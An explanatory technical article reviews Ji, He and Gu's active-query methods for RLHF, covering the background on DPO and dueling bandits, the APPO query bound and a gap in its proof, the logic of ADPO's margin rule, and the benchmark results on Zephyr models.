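# Asking for human preferences only when the model is uncertain: the APPO and ADPO algorithms of Ji, He and Gu

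## What problem does the paper address?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It needs a great many of these judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) propose to reduce the number by asking only when the model's own estimate leaves real doubt about which answer a person would prefer. They offer two algorithms. Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) has a mathematical guarantee on a simplified version of the problem. Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO) runs on real language models and has been tested in experiments, but it has no guarantee.

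### From a preference label to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one stage of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, it mostly teaches models style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

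The unit of data is small: a prompt, two responses, and one preference label, which is a judgement, by a person or a model, of which response is better. Nobody has to put a score on anything. To get from labels to scores, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

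If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The model therefore allows for noise, since the response with the lower reward is sometimes preferred. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

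The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Developers adjust it until the labels they collected look probable, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. Reinforcement learning comes next, commonly with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). But the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty for straying:

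$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the probabilities that the language model gives to possible responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

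### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

All this takes a second network and a lot of sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of both with a few lines of algebra. Fix one prompt, and the objective above equals

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

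where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$: the old probabilities, tilted towards high reward, more sharply when $\beta$ is small. (Ji and colleagues print this optimum with $\exp(r)$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is right only for $\beta = 1$; Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full form. The slip does no damage, because $\beta$ is back in its proper place in the reward formula that follows.)

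Now solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for text. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference. It cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the language model they are training:

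$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The two terms in the bracket are implicit rewards, and their difference is the reward margin. The size of that margin determines whether ADPO requests a label.

One pair with made-up numbers shows how it works. Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Ji and colleagues' experiments, and suppose that partway through training the log-probabilities of two responses look like this:

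| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, now | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −35 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| B | −38 | −41 | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 |

The margin is 0.8, so the model's implied chance that A wins is σ(0.8), or 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the label favours A and 1.17 if it favours B. The update is more than twice as large when the label favours B, because its size scales with the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. The reference model gave B the higher probability, but this does not affect the margin, which measures only how far training has moved each response. At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and every prediction is 50%.

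### Which labels are worth paying for?

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it needs as many labels as methods that do. Ji and colleagues call collecting so much human preference data "both costly and inefficient". Their example is Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, whose developers tuned it on about 62,000 labelled pairs.

It is an odd example, because no humans labelled those pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), who built the model and describe it in *Zephyr*, used a dataset called UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. They made the response with the highest average score the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser. The 62,000 figure therefore measures how many labels the recipe uses, not what human labels cost. The general complaint about the cost of human labels still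 holds. Tunstall and colleagues remark that careful collection of human feedback often comes at enormous cost, while their own training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. For a team that does use people, labels are the obvious thing to economise on.

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this. The learner chooses which examples to have labelled, in the hope that a few well-chosen labels will be as useful as many. In the pool-based version, it requests labels for the batch that looks most informative from a large unlabelled pool, updates the model, and repeats. In selective sampling, items arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request a label for each. Ji and colleagues build on selective sampling. APPO decides round by round, while ADPO receives its pairs in small batches but still decides for each pair separately.

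In the worked example, a label could easily contradict the model's prediction for a pair at 69%, but almost certainly would not for a pair at 99%, provided the 99% is reliable, so collecting that second label looks wasteful. There are other ways to choose which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews a growing set of methods for preference data, many of which borrow from experimental design, the part of statistics that studies which measurements to take to estimate an unknown quantity.

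### The problem as a game

To prove results about such a method, Ji and colleagues define the task precisely as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player has several arms to pull and learns only from the ones they try. "Dueling" means the feedback compares two arms without scoring either. "Contextual" means the best arm depends on the situation, which here is the prompt.

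In each round, the learner receives a prompt drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It picks two responses and decides whether to query, that is, to request a preference label for them. If it queries, the label is drawn using the Bradley-Terry probability above (the theory also allows other, similar curves). The learner never sees the rewards.

Suppose there is just one prompt, a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and three possible responses. A is clear and correct and has reward 0.9. B is correct but dull, at 0.7. C is wrong, at 0.3. Regret is the reward lost by choosing responses worse than the best available, summed over all $T$ rounds:

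$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r^*(x_t) - r(x_t, y_t^1)\big],$$

where $r^*$ is the best reward on offer and $y_t^1$ is the first response of the pair. Say that over ten rounds the learner puts C first once, B four times and A five times. Its regret is 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4. If it requested labels in five of those rounds, its query complexity, the total number of queries, is 5. The two accounts are separate. A query adds nothing to regret, and a poor first response adds to it whether or not anyone labels the pair.

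The formula ignores the second response. Most earlier work on dueling bandits counts both, so showing A and C together would add to the loss, whereas here it adds nothing. Ji and colleagues argue that users shown several candidates will take the best one, so only the selected response should count. This argument fits the formula only loosely, because the learner decides which response comes first before the user chooses. The definition matters for the result because APPO draws its second response uniformly at random. If that response counted, it would add an average loss of 0.27 per round in this example, indefinitely.

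The last quantity is the sub-optimality gap, $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero difference in reward, across all prompts, between a prompt's best response and a worse one. With the single prompt above, $\Delta$ is 0.2, the difference between A and B. If we added a prompt whose best response has reward 0.80 and whose runner-up has 0.79, $\Delta$ would drop to 0.01 for the whole problem.

Small gaps take many labels to detect because the labels are noisy. At a gap of 0.2, A beats B in only 55% of comparisons, and distinguishing that from an even split takes something like 400 comparisons. At a gap of 0.1, A wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600. The number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$ as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks.

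Ji and colleagues assume that $\Delta$ is not practically zero. They call this assumption mild, arguing that people cannot see very small differences in quality, so such responses may as well be treated as tied. As evidence, they note that the smallest gap in the Zephyr data is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10. But GPT-4 gave those scores, so the half-point step reflects how GPT-4 marks and is not evidence about what people can perceive.

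### A theorem for one algorithm, experiments for the other

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) appeared as a preprint on 14 February 2024. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in September 2025 with a Featured Certification, which TMLR (2025) announced in its weekly digest. The paper is also listed as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning for 2026, probably through the conference's track for published journal papers. ICML explains that papers in this track get a presentation slot but no further peer review and no place in the proceedings.

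Readers searching for ADPO may find other methods with the same or a similar name. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, uses the abbreviation for Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for handling noisy labels and ranked lists. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for a change to the DPO loss, and *ActiveDPO* (2025) presents a separate active-learning method.

The paper's theorem and experiments cover different algorithms. The theorem is about APPO and assumes that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. Under that assumption, and with suitable settings, regret is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of queries at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, however many rounds the learner plays. The closest earlier result, by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues, has a regret bound that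 grows with the square of the number of available responses, which makes it too large to be useful for text. The experiments test ADPO, which came close to or beat DPO's results on two seven-billion-parameter models, using about a quarter of the labels on one and just over half on the other. Language models do not have linear rewards over known features, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not directly apply to ADPO.

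## How can the number of queries stay bounded?

APPO requests a label only when its past queries reveal little about how the two responses differ. If responses can differ in only $d$ ways, each label leaves less to learn, until every pair falls below the uncertainty threshold and APPO stops requesting labels. The theorem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* turns this idea into a bound on the number of queries. The printed proof has a gap, which a small change to the algorithm repairs, and the bound is enormous.

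### What the theorem assumes

The reward is a linear function, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, with values between 0 and 1. The learner knows the feature map $\phi$, which turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into $d$ numbers, but has to estimate the weights $\theta^*$ from labels.

The link function $\sigma$, the curve that turns a reward difference into a preference probability, must have a slope of at least $\kappa$. Where the curve is flat, a change in reward hardly changes the labels, so they carry little information about the reward. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so the condition can hold only over a limited range of differences. For differences between $-1$ and $1$, the smallest slope is $\sigma(1)(1-\sigma(1)) \approx 0.197$.

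The cap on rewards is a stronger assumption than it looks. Under Bradley-Terry, it means that no response, however good, can beat any other, however bad, more than 73% of the time. People choosing between a correct answer and gibberish are not that noisy. Letting rewards span 5 would raise the ceiling to 99%, but $\kappa$ would drop to about 0.0066. The query bound contains a factor of $1/\kappa^2$ that the headline rate leaves out, and this factor would rise from 26 to about 22,600. (If all the gaps grew fivefold too, that would take back a factor of 25.)

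Finally, the sub-optimality gap $\Delta$ must be above zero, and the learner must know it, because it determines the query threshold $\Gamma$.

### One round of APPO

Each round goes as follows.

1. **Estimate the weights.** From the rounds it has queried so far, APPO computes the $\hat\theta$ that solves
$$\lambda\theta = \sum_{\text{queried}} \big(o - \sigma(\langle\theta, \phi^1-\phi^2\rangle)\big)(\phi^1-\phi^2),$$
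where $\phi^1$ and $\phi^2$ are the features of the two responses, $o$ is 1 if the first one won and 0 if it lost, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. The printed equation has a sign slip, which would lower the estimated reward of responses that win. The proof uses the correct sign.
2. **Draw a comparison response** $y^2$ uniformly at random.
3. **Choose optimistically.** For every possible response $y$, APPO computes a generous estimate of its advantage over $y^2$,
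$$\hat D(y) = \min\big\{\langle\hat\theta, \phi(y)-\phi^2\rangle + \rho\,\|\phi(y)-\phi^2\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\; 1\big\},$$
and makes the response with the highest value $y^1$.
4. **Test the width.** If $\|\phi^1-\phi^2\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \Gamma$, APPO skips the query and changes nothing.
5. **Otherwise, query.** APPO draws a new $y^1$ from its current policy, requests a label for the new pair, and adds the pair to its data. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each response by $\exp(\eta \hat D(y))$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and rescales.

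The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences APPO has already queried. It starts as $\lambda I$, and each query with feature difference $v$ adds $vv^\top$. The uncertainty width $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ is large when past queries cover the direction $v$ poorly.

Suppose there is one feature, every pair differs by exactly 1 in it, and $\lambda = 1$. After $n$ queries the width is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, so with $\Gamma = 0.1$ the learner queries 99 times and then stops. With ten features and pairs that differ in one feature at a time, each feature needs its own 99 queries, for a total of 990. The width depends on which pairs APPO has queried, not on how people answered. Once the width for a pair is down to $\Gamma$, APPO doesn't query that pair again, even if the two responses are so evenly matched that the next label would be close to a coin flip.

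### Why the queries run out

With $\Gamma$ of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O(d^2/\Delta), \qquad \text{Queries}(T) = \tilde O(d^2/\Delta^2).$$

The $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, but none that involve the number of rounds $T$.

The query bound comes from a budget. A query of width $w$ multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by $1+w^2$, and if no feature difference is longer than $L$, then $n$ queries can't push that determinant above $(\lambda + nL^2/d)^d$. Taking logarithms gives

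$$\sum_{\text{queried}} \min(1, w_t^2) \;\le\; 2d\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{nL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

If every queried pair is wider than $\Gamma$, each query uses at least $\Gamma^2$ of this budget, so $n\Gamma^2$ is at most the right-hand side. The left side grows linearly with $n$ and the right side only logarithmically, so $n$ is bounded. Ji and colleagues give the bound $16d\,\Gamma^{-2}\log(3LB/\Gamma)$, where $B$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$. They adapt this step and the width test from *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), which studies learners that observe rewards directly.

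Skipped rounds cost nothing. With high probability, the estimate of every reward difference is off by at most $\rho$ times the width, where the confidence radius $\rho$ is of order $\sqrt d/\kappa$. The optimistic estimate $\hat D$ is then never below the true advantage $D$, and never above it by more than $2\rho w$. Since $y^1$ has the highest $\hat D$ of all, higher even than that of the best response $y^*$,

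$$r(y^*) - r(y^1) \;\le\; \hat D(y^1) - D(y^1) \;\le\; 2\rho w \;\le\; 2\rho\Gamma \;<\; \Delta.$$

No response can lose an amount strictly between 0 and $\Delta$, so the loss is exactly zero.

If each queried round adds at most about $2\rho w$ of regret, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds their total regret by roughly $\rho\sqrt{n \cdot d}$. The number of queries $n$ is about $d/\Gamma^2$, so this bound is about $\rho d/\Gamma$. Substituting $\rho \approx \sqrt d$ and $\Gamma \approx \Delta/\sqrt d$ gives $d^2/\Delta$ for regret and $d^2/\Delta^2$ for queries.

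The bound is independent of $T$ only for a fixed failure probability $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues explain why for their own bound. When that bound fails, the regret could be as large as $T$, so a good bound on average regret requires $\delta$ to shrink like $1/T$, which brings back a factor of $\log T$.

### The pair APPO tests is not the pair it queries

The budget argument works only if every queried pair is wider than $\Gamma$, and APPO doesn't ensure this. It tests the pair formed by the optimistic choice and $y^2$. If that pair is wider than $\Gamma$, APPO discards the optimistic choice, draws a new first response from its policy, and queries the new pair without testing it.

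Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that $y^2$ is B. At the start, the optimistic choice is A, the width is large, and APPO decides to query. The policy is still uniform, so half the time the redraw produces B, and APPO asks a person to compare B with itself. The label is a coin flip. The feature difference is zero, so $\Sigma$ doesn't change and the query uses up none of the budget. The same can happen in the next round. In their lemma, Ji and colleagues claim a bound on the number of queries that holds on every run, but a long enough streak of such draws exceeds it. A weaker bound may well hold with high probability, but the printed proof contains no argument for one.

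The policy also causes a problem in the regret half of the proof. The width test selects prompts whose responses are unfamiliar, so the prompts in queried rounds are not ordinary draws from the prompt distribution. The proof treats them as ordinary draws when it bounds the policy's losses.

Querying the pair that passed the test fixes the problem. Every queried pair is then wider than $\Gamma$, so the ceiling on queries holds. By the same chain of inequalities used for skipped rounds, a queried round adds at most $2\rho w$ to the regret, so the regret is again of order $\rho d/\Gamma$. The original algorithm of Zhang and colleagues does the equivalent, testing an arm and then learning from it.

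The repaired version is a simpler algorithm that achieves the theorem's guarantee without a policy or policy updates, so the guarantee doesn't require the "proximal policy optimization" in APPO's name. Dropping it also removes a term that the $\tilde O$ hides, of order $d\sqrt{\log A}/\Delta$, where $A$ is the number of possible responses. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $\sqrt{\log A}$ is about 72, so this term would be comparable to the main one unless $d$ was at least that large. This analysis is based on the printed proof, and Ji and colleagues may have another way to close the gap in it.

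### From 400 queries to a trillion

A problem with $d = 10$ features and a gap of $\Delta = 0.5$, half the entire reward range, is very easy. The leading term $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 400, and one annotator could probably answer 400 queries in an afternoon.

Now put in the constants from the proof, with $L = B = 1$, $\kappa = 0.197$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The threshold is

$$\Gamma = \frac{\kappa\Delta}{2\sqrt d\,\iota}, \qquad \iota = 42\log\frac{126LB\sqrt d}{\kappa\Delta} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}.$$

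The first logarithm is about 8.31, so $\iota \approx 349 + 5 = 354$ and $\Gamma \approx 4.4\times10^{-5}$. The ceiling on queries is then

$$\frac{16 \times 10}{\Gamma^2}\,\log\frac{3}{\Gamma} \;\approx\; 8.3\times10^{10} \times 11.1 \;\approx\; 9\times10^{11}.$$

That is nearly a trillion queries. (One lemma prints $d$ in place of $\sqrt d$ in the formula for $\Gamma$, which would make it ten trillion, but the theorem and the last step of the lemma's proof use $\sqrt d$.)

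Most of this is slack. The proof needs only $n\Gamma^2 \le 2d\log(1+n/d)$ and $2\rho\Gamma < \Delta$, where $\rho = \big(1+\sqrt{d\log(1+n/d) + 2\log(1/\delta)}\big)/\kappa$. Solving these numerically instead of rounding up to simple formulas gives $\rho \approx 68$, $\Gamma \approx 0.0037$ and an upper bound of about 20 million queries.

A learner can query at most once per round, so even a bound of 20 million queries doesn't guarantee any savings on a run of 62,000 pairs, the size of the Zephyr dataset. The theorem does show that halving the gap roughly quadruples the bound, as does doubling the number of features. An actual run could need far fewer queries than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

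### Does text have a gap?

Even if GPT-4's half-point steps were good evidence about people, the gap of 0.5 that Ji and colleagues cite is on a scale of 0 to 10, while rewards in the theorem are at most 1. Rescaling the gap to match makes it 0.05, which raises the leading term for $d = 10$ from 400 to 40,000.

Their other defence is to count near-ties as ties, but the rounded rewards are then no longer exactly linear in the features. Zhang and colleagues showed that, in their setting, a linear learner keeps its guarantees with errors up to the order of $\Delta/\sqrt d$, and that beyond roughly that point the problem is not efficiently learnable. So the near-ties would have to be much closer than $\Delta$, with no responses between them and the next step down in reward. It is hard to see why text would be like that, since changing one word can make an answer very slightly worse.

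Part of the result holds even without a gap. If we replace $\Delta$ with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of our choosing, the repaired algorithm still makes at most $\tilde O(d^2/\varepsilon^2)$ queries and loses less than $\varepsilon$ in each skipped round. That may be enough for someone who only wants good responses from few labels. But the losses add up, and total regret can reach about $\varepsilon T + d^2/\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = d/\sqrt T$ minimises this and gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$, but the query bound is then of order $T$, so it guarantees no saving.

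The method also requires knowing $\Delta$. Ji and colleagues suggest finding it by grid search, but the learner never sees rewards, so it can't measure its own regret, and comparing candidate values would require labels that the theorem doesn't count. For learners that see rewards, Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, which runs several thresholds side by side, gets constant regret without knowing the gap.

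### Other algorithms that count queries

The most similar algorithm is AURORA, from Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. It keeps every preference function that fits the past labels well enough, lists the response that each ranks best, and queries only if the list has more than one entry. Ji and colleagues give its regret as $\tilde O(A^2d/\Delta)$ and its number of queries as $\tilde O(A^3d^2/\Delta^2)$, where $A$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses, $A^3$ is a billion, so APPO's removal of $A$ from the bounds is a real improvement. The comparison understates APPO's advantage because it omits a confidence parameter that appears squared and cubed in AURORA's bounds. For linear rewards, that parameter can grow like $d\log T$.

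AURORA, though, doesn't need to know $\Delta$, and its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed number of responses, even when the gap is tiny. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a version for problems where some prompts have very small gaps, with a penalty that grows with the number of rounds in which such prompts appear. They also show that any algorithm with the best worst-case regret must make about $A/\Delta^2$ queries on some problem, so no such algorithm can avoid the $1/\Delta^2$ in the query bound.

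AURORA's regret also counts both responses. By that measure, APPO's random second response would add about 270,000 to the regret over a million rounds in the earlier blue-sky example. The simple fix is to copy AURORA, which plays a single response twice when it doesn't query. APPO's second response would then add at most 1 to the regret per query, for a total of order $d^2/\Delta^2$. This no longer grows with $T$, but it is larger than the $d^2/\Delta$ stated in the theorem.

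For linear rewards, P-OMLE (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*) has the same query rate as APPO, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Such a policy need not have constant regret. Ji and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks the best response half the time and a response worse by $\Delta$ the other half. It is within $\Delta/2$ of the best, but its regret grows without bound.

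Ji, He and Gu criticize P-OMLE mainly because of its computation. At each step it searches over all policies and all plausible reward models together for the most promising combination, which is intractable in general. APPO replaces this search with the explicit bonus $\rho\,\|\phi(y)-\phi^2\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, but it still has to find the response with the highest $\hat D$ among all possible responses. For text, that means every string, and a string drawn uniformly at random for comparison would be gibberish. The computation still depends on $A$, even though the theorem removes it from the number of labels.

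In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove a regret bound without assuming a gap. Their measure of regret includes the KL penalty, and the bound is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For $\beta = 0.1$, that is about $T^{0.52}$. The bound grows polynomially with the number of responses and the range of rewards, whereas bounds for earlier optimistic methods grow exponentially with the reward range divided by $\beta$.

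They also show that the exponential dependence can occur, using an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. When it is uncertain how the two bad responses compare with the good one, an earlier method called VPO can sample the two bad ones and compare them with each other, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays stuck for exponentially many rounds. APPO's redraw has a milder form of the same flaw, since in both algorithms the labelled pair need not be the uncertain one. Li and Yan avoid this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. But their result covers only a setting without prompts, and their algorithm requests a label in every round.

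## How does ADPO change DPO, and what did the experiments find?

ADPO uses the same loss, response pairs and reference model as DPO, and changes only the source of each label. It requests a human label when the model's prediction doesn't clearly favour either response, and otherwise trains on that prediction as though a person had supplied it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* reports that ADPO scored higher than DPO on three multiple-choice benchmarks when using these self-generated labels, but there is little evidence that ADPO is good at choosing which pairs to ask about.

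### Ask below the threshold, guess above it

For each pair in a batch, ADPO computes the reward margin $m$, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. If $|m| \le \gamma$, it asks for a human preference label. If $|m| > \gamma$, it assigns a pseudo-label that prefers the response with the higher implicit reward. It then takes one standard DPO step on the whole batch, weighting real labels and pseudo-labels equally. DPO has to compute the margin anyway, so the rule adds almost no computation.

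For the Zephyr-Beta model, Ji and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1.3$. An implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so ADPO requires a human label unless the two log-ratios differ by more than 13 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that threshold, the model's predicted confidence is $\sigma(1.3)$, or 78.6%. A 13-nat difference means that training has raised the probability of one response relative to the other by a factor of about 440,000. Small shifts per token can produce this difference because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. For two responses of 260 tokens each, a shift of 0.025 nats per token in opposite directions is enough.

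Take a pair right at the threshold, with response A ahead. The pseudo-label favours A, so the update widens the margin, with a weight of 0.214 (the probability the model gave to B winning). A true label for A would do exactly the same. A true label for B would push the margin back with a weight of 0.786. If people prefer A with probability $p$, the average push from true labels is

$$0.214\,p - 0.786\,(1-p) = p - 0.786.$$

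True labels therefore correct the model's confidence in either direction, and on average they don't change it when it is already right. The pseudo-label pushes by +0.214 whatever $p$ is. It contains no new information about what people prefer and only makes the model more confident in its existing prediction.

Every margin starts at zero, so ADPO queries everything at first. The learning rate also rises gradually over the first tenth of the run, which keeps the margins small. By step 50, ADPO had pseudo-labelled 24 of about 3,200 pairs. Between steps 100 and 200 it pseudo-labelled 62% of pairs, and after that around 80%. About a third of its queries fell in the first 100 of roughly 950 steps, when it was mostly requesting labels for pairs in the order they arrived.

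### A small margin is not the same as a wide interval

APPO skips a query when its past queries already cover the difference between two responses. ADPO instead uses the predicted probability to measure uncertainty.

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun separate the two in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They use a confidence interval around the estimated reward difference between the two responses in a pair. The interval's width depends on how much relevant data the learner has, and its position relative to zero shows which response is ahead and by how much. The better response is clear once the whole interval is on one side of zero, which depends on both width and position. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by the half-width minus the size of the estimated difference, and query the pair with the highest score. A positive score means the interval still contains zero.

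Four made-up pairs show how the rules differ:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Width rule: query if half-width is above 1 | Margin rule: query if difference is at most 1.3 | Half-width minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 ± 2.0 | query | skip | −1.0 (settled) |
| B | 0.2 ± 0.5 | skip | query | 0.3 (open) |
| C | 2.0 ± 3.0 | query | skip | 1.0 (open) |
| D | 0.10 ± 0.05 | skip | query | −0.05 (settled) |

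The two rules disagree on every pair, and each makes the right decision on two of them. Pair D is a near-tie for which the learner already has an accurate estimate. Its next label will be close to a coin flip, but the margin rule requests it anyway. The margin rule's error on pair C is more serious. The model has trained on little that resembles this pair, but the estimated margin happens to be large, so ADPO skips the query and trains on the model's own predicted label. If that label is wrong, training on it can reinforce the error. APPO doesn't learn from the rounds it skips, so a bad skip can't corrupt its estimate.

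Zhao and Jun tested a rule that always picks the pair with the smallest margin. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data, with a linear reward on top of a frozen language model, it trailed their combined rule at first but eventually came close to it. On synthetic data where 40 of 100 pairs had small margins and shared one direction, the rule used its labels on those pairs, neglected the other directions, and finished well behind every alternative, including random selection. ADPO is less extreme because it queries every pair with a margin under the threshold, but it has no way to detect a neglected direction.

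Looking only at width also wastes labels. Zhao and Jun give an example with $d$ separate features, all easy except one with a tiny reward difference $\varepsilon$. A width-based rule needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels because it keeps querying the easy features, while the combined rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,000 labels versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

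### What theory covers for DPO

Ji and colleagues leave the theory of ADPO to future work. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, have since proved how the choice of pairs affects DPO, in a setting where the developer fixes a sampling distribution $D$ over pairs before collecting any labels. After $n$ labels, the policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is, up to constants,

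$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how strongly the margins of the sampled pairs respond to each direction in the model's parameters, much as APPO's $\Sigma$ records the feature differences of the pairs it has queried. $I$ measures how much each direction matters to the final policy's outputs, and the dagger is an inverse restricted to directions that comparisons can give information about. Suppose there are two directions, the first four times as important as the second, and each pair gives information about only one of them. Splitting the labels evenly gives $4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10$. Assigning two thirds of them to the first direction gives $6 + 3 = 9$, which is the minimum.

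The ideal design depends on the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead and show that this makes the design worse by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two sets of parameters are. In one test, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of 160,800 preference pairs. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the model had a higher win rate when trained on the half chosen by their design than on an arbitrary half.

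None of this covers ADPO, which chooses pairs as it learns and trains on pseudo-labels. The criterion is more like APPO's width test, and it can rank pairs before training starts, when every ADPO margin is zero. The lower bound, which is averaged over a prior on the true parameters, applies to any method of turning the $n$ labels into a policy, including methods that use pseudo-labels. Under its assumptions, which include a model class that contains the best policy, adding pseudo-labels to a fixed design could improve the constant but not the rate.

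### The main results

Ji and colleagues started from two seven-billion-parameter models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Zephyr-Beta on the 62,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and Zephyr-Gemma on the 6,751 pairs in dpo-mix-7k. Both datasets already had labels, so a "query" here means revealing a stored label. Each run made one pass through the data. ADPO and DPO took about the same time, roughly nine hours for Zephyr-Beta on four GPUs, so ADPO saves labels but not computation.

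Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). The other two test open-ended answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores responses to 80 multi-turn questions on a 10-point scale. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

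| Model and method | Queries | TruthfulQA | Average of the three multiple-choice tests | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta, SFT only | 0 | 40.36 | 59.79 | 6.39 | 4.59 |
| Zephyr-Beta, DPO | 62k | 45.15 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO | 16k | 52.25 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, SFT only | 0 | 46.92 | 61.13 | 5.59 | 0.13 |
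| Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | 6,751 | 52.07 | 64.67 | 5.72 | 3.68 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO | 3,652 | 57.55 | 67.24 | 6.51 | 3.81 |

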